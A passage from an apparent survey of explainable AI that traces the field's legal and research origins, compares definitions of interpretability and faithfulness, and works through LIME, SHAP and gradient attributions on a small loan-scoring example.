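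Debugging was another motive, perhaps the main one. Wachter and colleagues, who had good reason to stress the legal side, wrote in 2017 that machine-learning researchers had mostly been concerned with debugging and approximations that programmers could use to see which features mattered. Scientists look inside a model because it may have found a pattern in their data that they missed. Safety researchers want to know whether a model will behave as well in use as it did in testing. All of these people would have wanted explanations even if Europe had never passed a data protection law.

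### Two pushes in 2016

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (June 2016), Goodman and Flaxman presented the GDPR to computer scientists as an opportunity. They wrote that it would be hard on industry, but that researchers could take the lead in designing algorithms that avoid discrimination and allow explanation. They also noted that regulators could fine companies up to 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

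The phrase "right to explanation" spread well beyond their paper. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, describe how the media and some of the technical press presented it as a new right, although they thought the text too muddled to guarantee one. The Court of Justice settled the question only in 2025. For nearly nine years, researchers cited a right whose existence lawyers disputed.

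Goodman and Flaxman's paper is also evidence that interest was already growing. They called interpretability an increasingly active area of research and cited a workshop on it at a leading machine-learning conference that year, as well as a 2012 paper on making models interpretable.

The other push came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which called for proposals in August 2016. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) sets out the aims of its XAI programme, which were to produce models that were easier to explain but still highly accurate, and to help users understand a system's strengths and weaknesses and anticipate its behaviour. The intended users were intelligence analysts, who must decide whether to follow up what a program flags, and operators of autonomous vehicles and other machines. They needed to know when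 to trust a machine, which is a different problem from telling an applicant why a lender refused a loan.

The research ran from 2017 to 2021, and the lessons participants drew from it had little to do with law. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) looked back on their part in the programme in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They reported that many agents which seemed to perform well were extremely brittle. They also found that people formed wildly wrong ideas of how an AI system worked and were slow to give them up.

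*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) credits DARPA with turning XAI into a formal field and the GDPR with making it a matter of compliance. That division is reasonable, but the paper overstates the role of DARPA's programme when it lists LIME among the techniques the programme funded, because LIME had been online for about six months when DARPA issued its call.

The order of events is as follows:

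| Date | Legislation and rulings | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | US lenders must give reasons for refusals (1977); France passes its data protection law (1978) | MYCIN shows doctors the rules behind its advice |
| 1995 | EU directive mentions the "logic involved" | |
| 2004 | | First use of the abbreviation XAI |
| 2012 | Commission proposes the GDPR | |
| 2013 | | Saliency maps for image classifiers |
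| February 2016 | | LIME |
| April 2016 | EU adopts the GDPR | |
| June 2016 | | Goodman and Flaxman on the "right to explanation" |
| August 2016 | | DARPA calls for proposals |
| November 2017 | | Counterfactual explanations as a response to the GDPR debate |
| 2018 | GDPR takes effect (May) | FICO's competition in explaining credit models |
| 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | DARPA's programme ends |
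| 2024 | EU adopts the AI Act | |
| 2025 | Court of Justice rules in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | |

The GDPR and the DARPA programme arrived within four months of each other, so either could explain a rise in publications after 2016. So could the success of deep learning, which put more opaque models into use. Those who credit the law mostly rely on their knowledge of the field rather than on publication counts. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) makes the narrower and more plausible claim that interest in XAI in the legal context spread widely with the GDPR. Counting the papers that give the GDPR or the AI Act as their motive would be useful, but it would measure how researchers justify their work, and some may cite the law for work they would have done anyway.

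### Methods designed around legal duties

The oldest example comes from credit scoring. The commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing an applicant's points for each input with the average. This is a simple form of feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in a prediction. American lenders were producing such explanations from scorecards long before computer scientists named them.

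Counterfactual explanations are the clearest modern case. Wachter and colleagues, two of whom had written the 2017 paper denying that the GDPR contained a right to explanation, started from three aims a person might have after being refused: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change to get a better result next time. A counterfactual can help with all three without revealing how the model works, so it avoids much of the conflict over trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues then compared the idea with the GDPR, provision by provision.

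The GDPR's shortcomings shaped Wachter and colleagues' proposal as much as its demands did. They still denied that the regulation created a binding right to explanation, and they thought it offered little support for any of their three aims. Their proposal went beyond compliance, since they wanted companies to give counterfactuals for favourable as well as unfavourable decisions, even where a human had made the final choice.

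Researchers were already computing counterfactuals for images, searching for the smallest change that would make a classifier mislabel an image, to show how easily the classifier could be fooled. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". David Martens and Foster Provost had earlier looked for the words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a website as adult. The legal purpose did affect the design. Image attacks tend to change many pixels slightly, which is useless as advice, so Wachter and colleagues measured distance in a way that favours changing only a few inputs. An applicant might then be told to lower their debt rather than to make tiny adjustments to thirty entries in a credit file.

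In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of CK, who had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court's one concrete suggestion was a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how different personal data would have changed the result. The research may therefore have influenced the law as well.

The third example is the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which the scoring company FICO announced in December 2017 with Google and researchers from several universities. Entrants in the competition, which ran through 2018, received about 10,000 anonymised records of people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. They had to predict who would repay over two years and explain the predictions. FICO had a commercial interest in such explanations because it already supplied lenders with the reasons they have to state, and a more complex model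 would be hard to sell without similar reasons. Cynthia Rudin has written that the task was to build a complicated black box and then explain it, but her team submitted a readable model instead.

Most widely used explanation methods were not developed in response to legislation. Sovrano and colleagues searched 30 survey articles covering more than 100 algorithms, concentrated on those that at least ten of the surveys cited, and scored ten methods against the AI Act. Five of the ten are older than the GDPR, including LIME and a 2001 method for plotting a feature's average effect. Nine are older than the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so they could not have been designed for it. The selection favours established methods, which a company would probably find first, but it can't show what researchers have turned to recently.

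### Money and customers

DARPA's money went to universities and contractors, and it also helped build the field's literature. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a large review that covers earlier experiments on explanation, was written for the programme with funds from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

DARPA's choices affected what kind of explanation researchers worked on. The programme planned three strategies: changing deep networks to make them easier to explain, building interpretable models, and fitting a readable model to imitate an opaque one. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) found that in practice it concentrated largely on deep learning, with post-hoc explanations of single decisions. Afroogh and colleagues think the programme made readable models something of an afterthought.

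It is harder to show that European law created comparable demand. The possible fines were large, but until 2025 a company could argue that it owed people only general information about its system. A company that watched CK's long attempt to enforce her judgment would have had little reason to pay for accurate explanations of individual decisions. In *The Role of Explainable AI (XAI) in EU Law Compliance* (2025), an interview with the consultancy statworx, the law professor Elena Dubovitskaya suggested that existing laws such as the GDPR could drive the development of XAI methods. Her suggestion is a forecast, and a consultancy has an interest in publishing it.

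The demand for explanations is much easier to see in American consumer credit, because a lender must give reasons whatever model it uses. Lenders using scorecards could get those reasons with almost no extra work, but those that switched to boosted trees for accuracy needed another way to produce them.

The easiest way to comply was to keep the existing model. Suppose the lender from the loan example uses the three boosted trees. With a post-hoc tool, it can keep all three, run the tool on the application and print "high debt" on the notice. Switching to a readable model would give applicants better letters, but the lender would first have to spend money retraining, checking accuracy and fairness again, resetting the approval threshold, and persuading its risk staff that the replacement is sound.

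Vendors had similar reasons. A company can sell a model-agnostic tool to any lender, and the lender doesn't have to publish anything about how it scores people. Regulation B also suits such tools because it requires only a short list of factors, and a tool that ranks the inputs produces a list in the right format. The list may not be correct, and an applicant can rarely check it.

### How much law the research contains

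Much of the detailed work on what the law requires of explainable AI (XAI) is recent, which suggests that researchers did not build XAI mainly to satisfy the law. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. Each area required different properties, so a method that was adequate for a product-safety file could be inadequate for a refused applicant. Existing methods did not fully meet the requirements of any area, and the biggest problems concerned the correctness of explanations and estimates of their reliability.

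*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal scholars directly what they expected from XAI methods, almost nine years after the GDPR was adopted. Computer scientists tend to treat comprehensibility as a matter of degree. For lawyers it is also a condition of validity, because a person who can't understand an explanation can't use it to contest the decision.

In 2026 Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber published a systematic review of the literature meant to connect XAI with the law. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the review found that most of this literature fails to do so. This is more damaging than a similar finding about XAI literature in general would be, because these papers were written to address the law.

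Sovrano and colleagues tried to match explanation methods to the AI Act. A legal expert on the team worked out whom each provision protects, what has to be explained and when, and the team translated the results into properties such as faithfulness and stability. They had no measure of those properties that worked for every method, so they scored each method from 1 to 5 by judgment, revising initial estimates from ChatGPT. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

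The missing measures reflect what the wider field rewards. *Position* (2026), which argues for firmer foundations in explainability research, used a language model to help survey 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% presented new methods, and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Most legally minded researchers publish elsewhere, so the survey probably understates their work. But many of the tools come from these conferences, and a judge deciding whether an explanation gives the "procedure and principles actually applied" would need a definition of this kind to test it against.

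## What do "explanation" and "interpretability" mean?

To test an explanation, a judge has to know what would make it fail, and researchers have never agreed on that. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or show something to people in a way they can understand. Other papers often cite this definition, but it is too broad to settle most questions about whether a model is interpretable. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, point out that experts can explain how neural networks operate in general and still call them black boxes. There are narrower definitions, but a model can meet one without meeting another.

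### Properties of the model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three properties people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and the model's weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has a meaning that someone could put into words. It is algorithmically transparent if experts understand its training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution. The one-line loan formula has all three properties.

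Lipton warns against relying too much on decomposability. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. Either weight is easy to put into words, but a reader who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

There is no standard way to measure these properties. For example, *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that tested simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about what happens when one variable changes. The meanings of the terms have also changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) takes its categories partly from Lipton but applies "algorithmic transparency" to the path from input to output, which is a property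 of the finished model. A neural network with published weights could meet that definition but not Lipton's.

Rudin argues that no single definition can work, because what people need from a model differs between fields. In her view, an interpretable model is one whose form obeys constraints chosen for its field. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write this as a training problem. Among the permitted models f, the program looks for the one that minimises

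average loss(f) + C × interpretability penalty(f),

subject to any fixed constraints on f. The number C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a more readable model.

In the loan example, let the loss be the average squared error and the penalty be the number of leaves on the tree. The four-leaf tree has a loss of 0. A three-leaf tree that gives 25 points to everyone without a steady income has a loss of 12.5. If C is 20, the total is 0 + 20 × 4 = 80 for the larger tree and 12.5 + 20 × 3 = 72.5 for the smaller one, so training produces the smaller tree. Both trees lead to the same four decisions, because the lender was already refusing everyone without a steady income.

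A model meets this definition if it satisfies its field's list of requirements. The list usually includes sparsity, or using few inputs or rules, for tabular data but not for photographs, because an image classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Laub and colleagues drew up a list of six requirements for insurance pricing, including an exact description of each input's effect and of every interaction. A neural network can qualify even if nobody knows what its individual weights mean. The list makes the test concrete, but people still have to choose the requirements.

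### What people can do with an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim would rather test explanations than argue about the form of the model, and they describe three levels of testing. The most demanding, application-grounded evaluation, has real users perform a real task. A bank might check whether its loan officers catch more errors with the explanations being tested than with ones written by a colleague. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks and often lay people, who might read an explanation and predict the model's output, say what change to the input would alter that output, or choose the better of two explanations. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a stand-in for explanation quality, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree. It costs little, but it is useful only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the stand-in matters.

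In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people want when they ask for an explanation. He found that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unsaid. In his example, a program labels a picture as a spider, and the user asks why it isn't a beetle. The program can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning the number of eyes.

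The right answer depends on which alternative the person asking has in mind. If the refused applicant asks why they scored 40 rather than 90, the reason is their high debt. If they ask why they scored 40 rather than 20, the reason is their steady income. A full list of the model's calculations answers both questions, but the applicant has to find the relevant part. *Explainable AI* (2017), another paper that Miller co-wrote, notes that a contrastive question is often easier to answer because one only has to understand the difference between the two cases.

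Miller also found that people expect one or two selected causes rather than all of them, that they find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes. Some philosophers doubt that contrast is so fundamental. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports David-Hillel Ruben's objection that traditional theories of explanation can already handle contrasts. He may be right, but that is no reason for a lender to ignore the question its applicants are asking.

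### Faithfulness and plausibility

A short, contrastive answer can satisfy an applicant and still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. One example is a program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its text will probably sound sensible, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge relies on it to decide a defendant's case.

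The distinction also limits what user tests can prove. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and would make better decisions, so the system would pass an application-grounded test. Yet its highlights would misrepresent which words affected the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings measure plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a test is useful only if the explanation could fail it.

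A faithful explanation should reflect the model's "reasoning", which is harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume two models reason alike if they always make the same predictions. The loan tree and the three boosted trees always agree, so on this assumption they should receive the same explanation, although one reaches 40 through two questions and the other by computing 65 − 15 − 10. Rudin rejects this assumption. If a model uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, an explanation that mentions race might match every prediction and still be wrong about what the model computes. The Court of Justice's phrase "actually applied" fits Rudin's view better.

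Rudin also holds that interpretable models supply their own faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that researchers should verify any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Researchers had made this claim about attention, a part of many language models that weights the words in a text, before experiments cast doubt on it. The warning matters little for a decision tree with four leaves, where the path through the tree is the whole calculation. It matters for models in which people can read one component but have to guess about the rest.

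Jacovi and Goldberg expect perfect faithfulness to remain unattainable for complex models, and want researchers to measure degrees of it. This makes sense for comparing methods but is less reassuring for an individual. If explanations are right for 90% of applicants, as in an example of Rudin's, no applicant can tell whether theirs is among the 10% that are wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring faithfulness separately for different kinds of input, which would at least show who is most at risk of a false explanation.

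### Four hard cases

Suppose a lender uses a linear model with 5,000 inputs. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost 14 hours to calculate one score, so the model is not simulatable. It is decomposable if its inputs are meaningful, and experts understand its training very well. A computer could answer the applicant's contrastive question by listing the three inputs that most separate the applicant from people the lender approved. But if thousands of inputs each contribute a little, those three might account for very little of the difference in scores.

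In a decision tree 30 levels deep, an applicant's path contains at most 30 questions, which anyone could follow in a few minutes, but the whole tree can have more than a billion leaves. Lipton observes that simulatability therefore has two meanings, one based on the number of steps for a single case and the other on the size of the model.

The three-unit loan network is a sparse neural network that a person can work through by hand. Lipton argues that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep decision tree. But the loan network lacks algorithmic transparency, because nobody can guarantee in advance that training a neural network will succeed.

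Finally, a model could use the rule "refuse if input 17 is above 0.4 and input 203 is below 1.2", where a program built both inputs by combining hundreds of others. People could easily apply this rule and predict its output very well, but nobody could say what it means or notice if it was unfair. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's properties as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. This rule is a counterexample if simulating a model only means being able to do its calculation.

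| Test | Linear model, 5,000 inputs | Tree, 30 levels | Small sparse network | Short rule, obscure inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | No | One path, but not the whole tree | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposable | Yes, if inputs are meaningful | Yes, if inputs are meaningful | Only if each unit has a clear role | No |
| Sparse | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Useful answer to "why refused rather than approved?" | Perhaps, from a few large contributions | Usually | Yes | No |

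Each of these models is an exact account of itself, so they are all equally faithful, but they differ in what a reader can do with that account.

### A testable criterion and a heart-risk model

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test for inherent explainability that a regulator could apply. The developer draws the model as a network of calculations and divides it into parts. For each part, the developer writes an annotation, which states what the part does and gives evidence for that claim. Further annotations describe how the parts combine, because a reader who knows that one part handles age and another blood pressure still doesn't know whether the model adds or multiplies them. A model passes if valid annotations can cover every part and every combination, up to the model as a whole. A model that fails might still be explainable in some other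 way.

For the loan formula, the annotations would be that, from a starting score of 20, a steady income adds 20 points, low debt adds 10, and having both adds another 40. A dense neural network is much harder to divide into parts. Merry and colleagues describe one with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. It has 336 connections, and any set of them could be a part, which gives 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, possibilities. That is too many to search through, but there may be other ways to divide the network. In a sparse network, the missing connections suggest where to divide it.

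The criterion is hard to apply to large linear models. Merry and colleagues discuss one with 10,000 inputs, where "all the inputs add up" is a correct account of how the parts combine. They admit this account satisfies the formal conditions but say it explains nothing to most audiences. Yet they accept an equally brief account of decision trees, that exactly one path applies to each case, without asking how many paths there are. By that reasoning, a tree 30 levels deep could meet the criterion. In both cases the result depends on whether an audience finds the account understandable, which the formal conditions don't settle.

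Merry and colleagues' main example is PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate a patient's five-year risk of heart attack, stroke and related disease. Its developers fitted it to the records of about 400,000 patients, and it has 12 predictors and three interactions. Merry and colleagues wrote 12 annotations for the predictors, four for groups of predictors such as demographics and treatment, and one for the whole model. The annotation for age is the claim that each additional year raises risk by 7 to 8%, with the model's coefficients as evidence. Merry and colleagues conclude that PREDICT meets the criterion.

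But some of the annotations are wrong. One gives former smokers a 15 to 25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the figures given as evidence show 8 to 9%. Another has diabetes roughly doubling a 40-year-old woman's risk, but the coefficients printed with it imply a factor of about 2.5. A generative AI tool wrote the first draft in about 15 minutes, and the researchers then spent about two hours refining it and checked the claims by hand. The paper still has a placeholder for the number of hours spent on close review.

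The published explanation does not yet meet the criterion, which requires every annotation to be valid. Correcting the numbers would be easy, and PREDICT is probably explainable in the intended sense. An advantage of the format is that each claim appears next to its evidence, so a reader with a calculator can find the mistakes.

### Whether interpretability is the wrong goal

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that researchers should stop treating interpretability as the problem to solve. Krishnan's first premise is that the word has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technical property such as sparsity captures it. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, adds that people could be asking to understand the prediction, the inner workings or the reasons for the prediction. The hard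 cases support this. But the narrower definitions are precise enough to use. For example, a lender could promise a decision tree with no more than ten leaves.

Krishnan's next premise is that a causal account is not a justification. Tracing a signal through a neural network is like answering "why did you say that?" by describing your neurons firing. This premise is persuasive for large networks but less so for the loan tree, where "high debt" both led to the refusal and is the reason a loan officer would give. Even there, tracing the tree's steps can't establish that high debt is a good reason.

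Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability as a means to other things, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, and can often get those things in other ways. For example, a lender can compare approval rates for men and women without knowing how the model works. Krishnan concludes that researchers who insist on interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem. Grote takes a similar view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity matters insofar as it could stop a model from working in new settings or lead doctors to use it badly.

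Doshi-Velez and Kim had already suggested a reply, which is that people often need explanations because they can't specify their goals completely. A lender can test for the biases it has thought of, but someone reading the model might notice one that nobody had considered. A refused applicant also has different purposes from the lender. They can't learn from equal approval rates whether the lender mixed up their file with someone else's, so they need an account of their own case. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept, but the argument does show that one should ask what an explanation is for before choosing a method.

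### Four things that people call an explanation

Lawyers and engineers use the word "explanation" for at least four things, and the applicant with a steady income and high debt could receive any of them.

Engineers usually use "explanation" to mean an account of what caused the output. For example, the model started at 20 points and added 20 for the applicant's steady income. Because the debt was high, it didn't add the 10 points for low debt or the 40 for having both steady income and low debt. Whether this account is true doesn't depend on what one thinks of the lender. It describes the model and doesn't show whether people with high debt really are less likely to repay.

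A justification shows that the decision was right under a rule. For example, the lender could say that it lends only to people with a steady income and low debt, that the law allows it to consider debt, and that this applicant's debt is high. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "why" in the sense of "how come?" and "why" in the sense of "what for?". Physics explains how come planets are round, while ball bearings are round because their makers wanted them to roll, which is a "what for" explanation. A causal account can be fully accurate even when the decision has no justification. If the model deducted points for an applicant's religion, the lender could report this accurately and would still have broken the law. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses "justification" more broadly, to cover whether an organisation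 should be using the model at all.

Advice on how to get a different result is called recourse. The lender might tell the applicant to reduce their debt and apply again, because they would then score 90. The advice is useful only if the applicant can follow it and the lender still uses the same model when they do. The advice may also have little to do with whether the applicant can repay a loan. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits and spending no more than before.

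Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct. If the debt in the file belongs to somebody else, the applicant needs grounds to demand that the lender revoke the decision. Huang and Grote call this contestability. "Your recorded debt is too high" would prompt the applicant to check the record, while "pay off some debt" might lead them to look for ways to save money.

Documentation for a supervisor covers the model as a whole. For the loan model, it would include the formula, the threshold of 60, the source of the training data and the error rates for different groups of applicants. Some developers publish a short version called a model card. The documentation can be long and technical because its readers are experts, and the lender has to show that the model is reliable. An applicant who contests a decision usually has to find the error themselves, and average error rates don't explain why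 they scored 40.

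## How do post-hoc explanation methods work?

Most post-hoc methods automate the engineer's kind of explanation, which describes how the inputs led to the score. A program compares the applicant's score with the scores the model gives to other inputs, real or invented, and summarises the differences. The methods differ in which other inputs they use, so they can return different numbers for the same refusal, all calculated correctly. The case of the refused loan applicant, who has a steady income, high debt and a score of 40, is small enough to check by hand.

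### Local surrogates

LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Make many variations of the case by changing some of its inputs at random.
2. Run the black box on each variation and record the score.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
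4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few inputs, to the weighted scores.

The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where z runs over the variations, f(z) is the black box's score, π(z) is the weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The user gets one coefficient per input, and has to choose how to create the variations, how fast the weight falls with distance, and how many inputs the explanation may contain.

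For the loan model, the four possible applicants can serve as the variations. Suppose they first get equal weight. The slopes are then the average differences that the two advantages make, 65 − 25 = 40 for steady income and 60 − 30 = 30 for low debt, and the fitted model is

score ≈ 10 + 40 × I + 30 × D.

The linear model gives the refused applicant 50 points instead of 40. It is off by 10 for everyone else too, because a linear model can't reproduce the interaction.

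LIME would give less weight to applicants who are less like the refused one. Let w be the weight of an applicant who differs in one input, and w² the weight of one who differs in both. The slopes are then

steady income: 20 + 40w/(1 + w)

low debt: 50 − 40w/(1 + w).

With w = 1, these are the 40 and 30 from before. With w = 0.25 they are 28 and 42, and as w approaches 0 they approach 20 and 50. Below w = 0.6, debt is a bigger factor than income. The ranking therefore depends on how narrow a neighbourhood the user picks, and the method provides no way to determine the right width.

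LIME's g is the best fit for the chosen weights, but it may still be a bad fit. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly nonlinear even near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit on the sampled variations and showing it to the user.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out mathematically what the default version for tabular data computes. It splits each numerical input into four ranges, then creates variations by picking a range at random for each input separately and drawing a value from within it. The surrogate uses only whether each value in a variation falls in the same range as the applicant's, so a reason might be "income between 2,000 and 2,900 euros". Two applicants whose values all fall in the same ranges therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise,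 while very similar applicants on either side of a boundary can get completely different ones. Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that an input's coefficient can be zero at certain widths.

### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), treats a model's inputs as the players and the difference between an applicant's score and the average score as the winnings.

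The calculation needs a value v(S) for every set S of inputs. This is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary over a background, a collection of cases that the user supplies. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common in the background:

| Inputs fixed at the applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | (20 + 40 + 30 + 90) / 4 = 45 |
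| Steady income | (40 + 90) / 2 = 65 |
| High debt | (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 |
| Both | 40 |

If the program fixes income first, income adds 20 points and debt then takes away 25. If it fixes debt first, debt takes away 15 and income then adds 10. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so income gets (20 + 10) / 2 = +15 and debt gets (−25 − 15) / 2 = −20. For d inputs, the contribution of input i is

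φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The contributions always sum to the difference from the average, here 45 + 15 − 20 = 40. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They also require that an input missing from the case gets a contribution of zero, and that an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. The proof assumes v is already chosen, so it doesn't settle which background to use.

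The applicant would gain 50 points by lowering their debt, not the 20 that its contribution of −20 might suggest. Different models can also produce the same contributions. The formula 10 + 30 × I + 40 × D has the same average of 45, gives this applicant the same 40 points and produces the same contributions of +15 and −20. But under that formula low debt adds 40 points for everyone, which isn't true of the loan model.

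With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets S, so programs need shortcuts. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, but with weights chosen to make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A variation that keeps s of the applicant's d inputs gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs out of d. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, which forces the surrogate to match the average and the applicant's score exactly. In the loan example, the contributions must therefore sum to −5. Fixing income alone gives +20 and fixing debt alone gives −15, which sum to +5. That is 10 too much, and since both variations have the same weight, the fit takes 5 off each and arrives at +15 and −20. With many inputs, Kernel SHAP fits a sample of the variations, and its results are estimates.

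### The choice of background

The background can also be a single reference case. The table shows how the refused applicant's contributions depend on it.

| Reference | Its score | Steady income | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither advantage | 20 | +20 | 0 |
| Low debt only | 30 | +40 | −30 |
| Steady income only (the applicant's own kind) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Both advantages | 90 | 0 | −50 |
| All four, equally common | 45 | +15 | −20 |

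The last row is the average of the other four. Every row correctly explains the same score, but each compares it with a different reference. A lender that used applicants with neither advantage as its reference would report that debt contributed nothing, although lowering debt is the only change that would get this applicant the loan. Approved applicants seem the right reference for a refusal letter, much like the applicants who just passed, whom the commentary on Regulation B uses for comparison.

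Users must also decide how to handle correlated inputs. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown inputs from the whole background, whatever the known inputs are. Observational SHAP draws them only from background cases that share the applicant's known values. The two versions agree if all inputs are independent, as in the loan example.

Now suppose the lender also records whether applicants have savings. The model doesn't use this input, but in the background data the people with savings are exactly the people with low debt. The refused applicant has no savings.

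| Version | Steady income | High debt | No savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | +15 | −20 | 0 |
| Observational | +13.3 | −9.2 | −9.2 |

Observational SHAP divides the attribution equally between debt and savings, because knowing either one reveals the other. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the same point with a model that returns its first input, and warns that the observational version can mislead when inputs are highly correlated. The weakness of the interventional version is that it runs the model on people with high debt and high savings, who don't exist in this background data, and nobody knows whether a model behaves sensibly on cases unlike its training data.

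Researchers disagree about which version is better. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that some recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose because the observational version confuses correlation with cause, while others prefer the observational version in risk management because it avoids impossible cases. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or about the world. In one of their experiments, a simulated drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational version found more of the 40 than the interventional version did.

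For loans, Chen and colleagues favour the interventional version. They trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and changed as many as ten of them to the average, highest first. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to inevitable, because in a linear model like theirs, an input's interventional SHAP value is exactly how much the model's output falls when that input is set to the average.

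The legal argument is stronger, because the lender did not score "no savings" as a factor, so it could not appear on an American refusal notice. An auditor might still want the observational version, because it can show that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out.

### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the model's score changes when one input changes slightly. Computing it requires access to the model's internals and a score that changes smoothly with the inputs, so the model is usually a neural network. The score from boosted trees is constant between splits, so its gradients are zero almost everywhere. For images, a saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel. The user chooses very little, mainly which output to explain.

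If the loan formula also accepts values between 0 and 1, its gradient is 20 + 40 × D for income and 10 + 40 × I for low debt. For the refused applicant, these are 20 and 50, the same slopes that LIME approaches when its neighbourhood is very narrow. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found more generally that the coefficients of a simplified version of LIME are roughly proportional to the model's gradients.

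A gradient can depend on how the model behaves at inputs that no applicant has. The three-unit loan network gives all four kinds of applicant the same scores as the formula, but it computes the interaction as I + D − 1, with negative values set to zero. The refused applicant is at the point where this unit switches on. The slope towards low debt is 50, but most software would report 10 because it treats the unit's slope at that point as zero.

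Gradients also miss inputs whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual case x:

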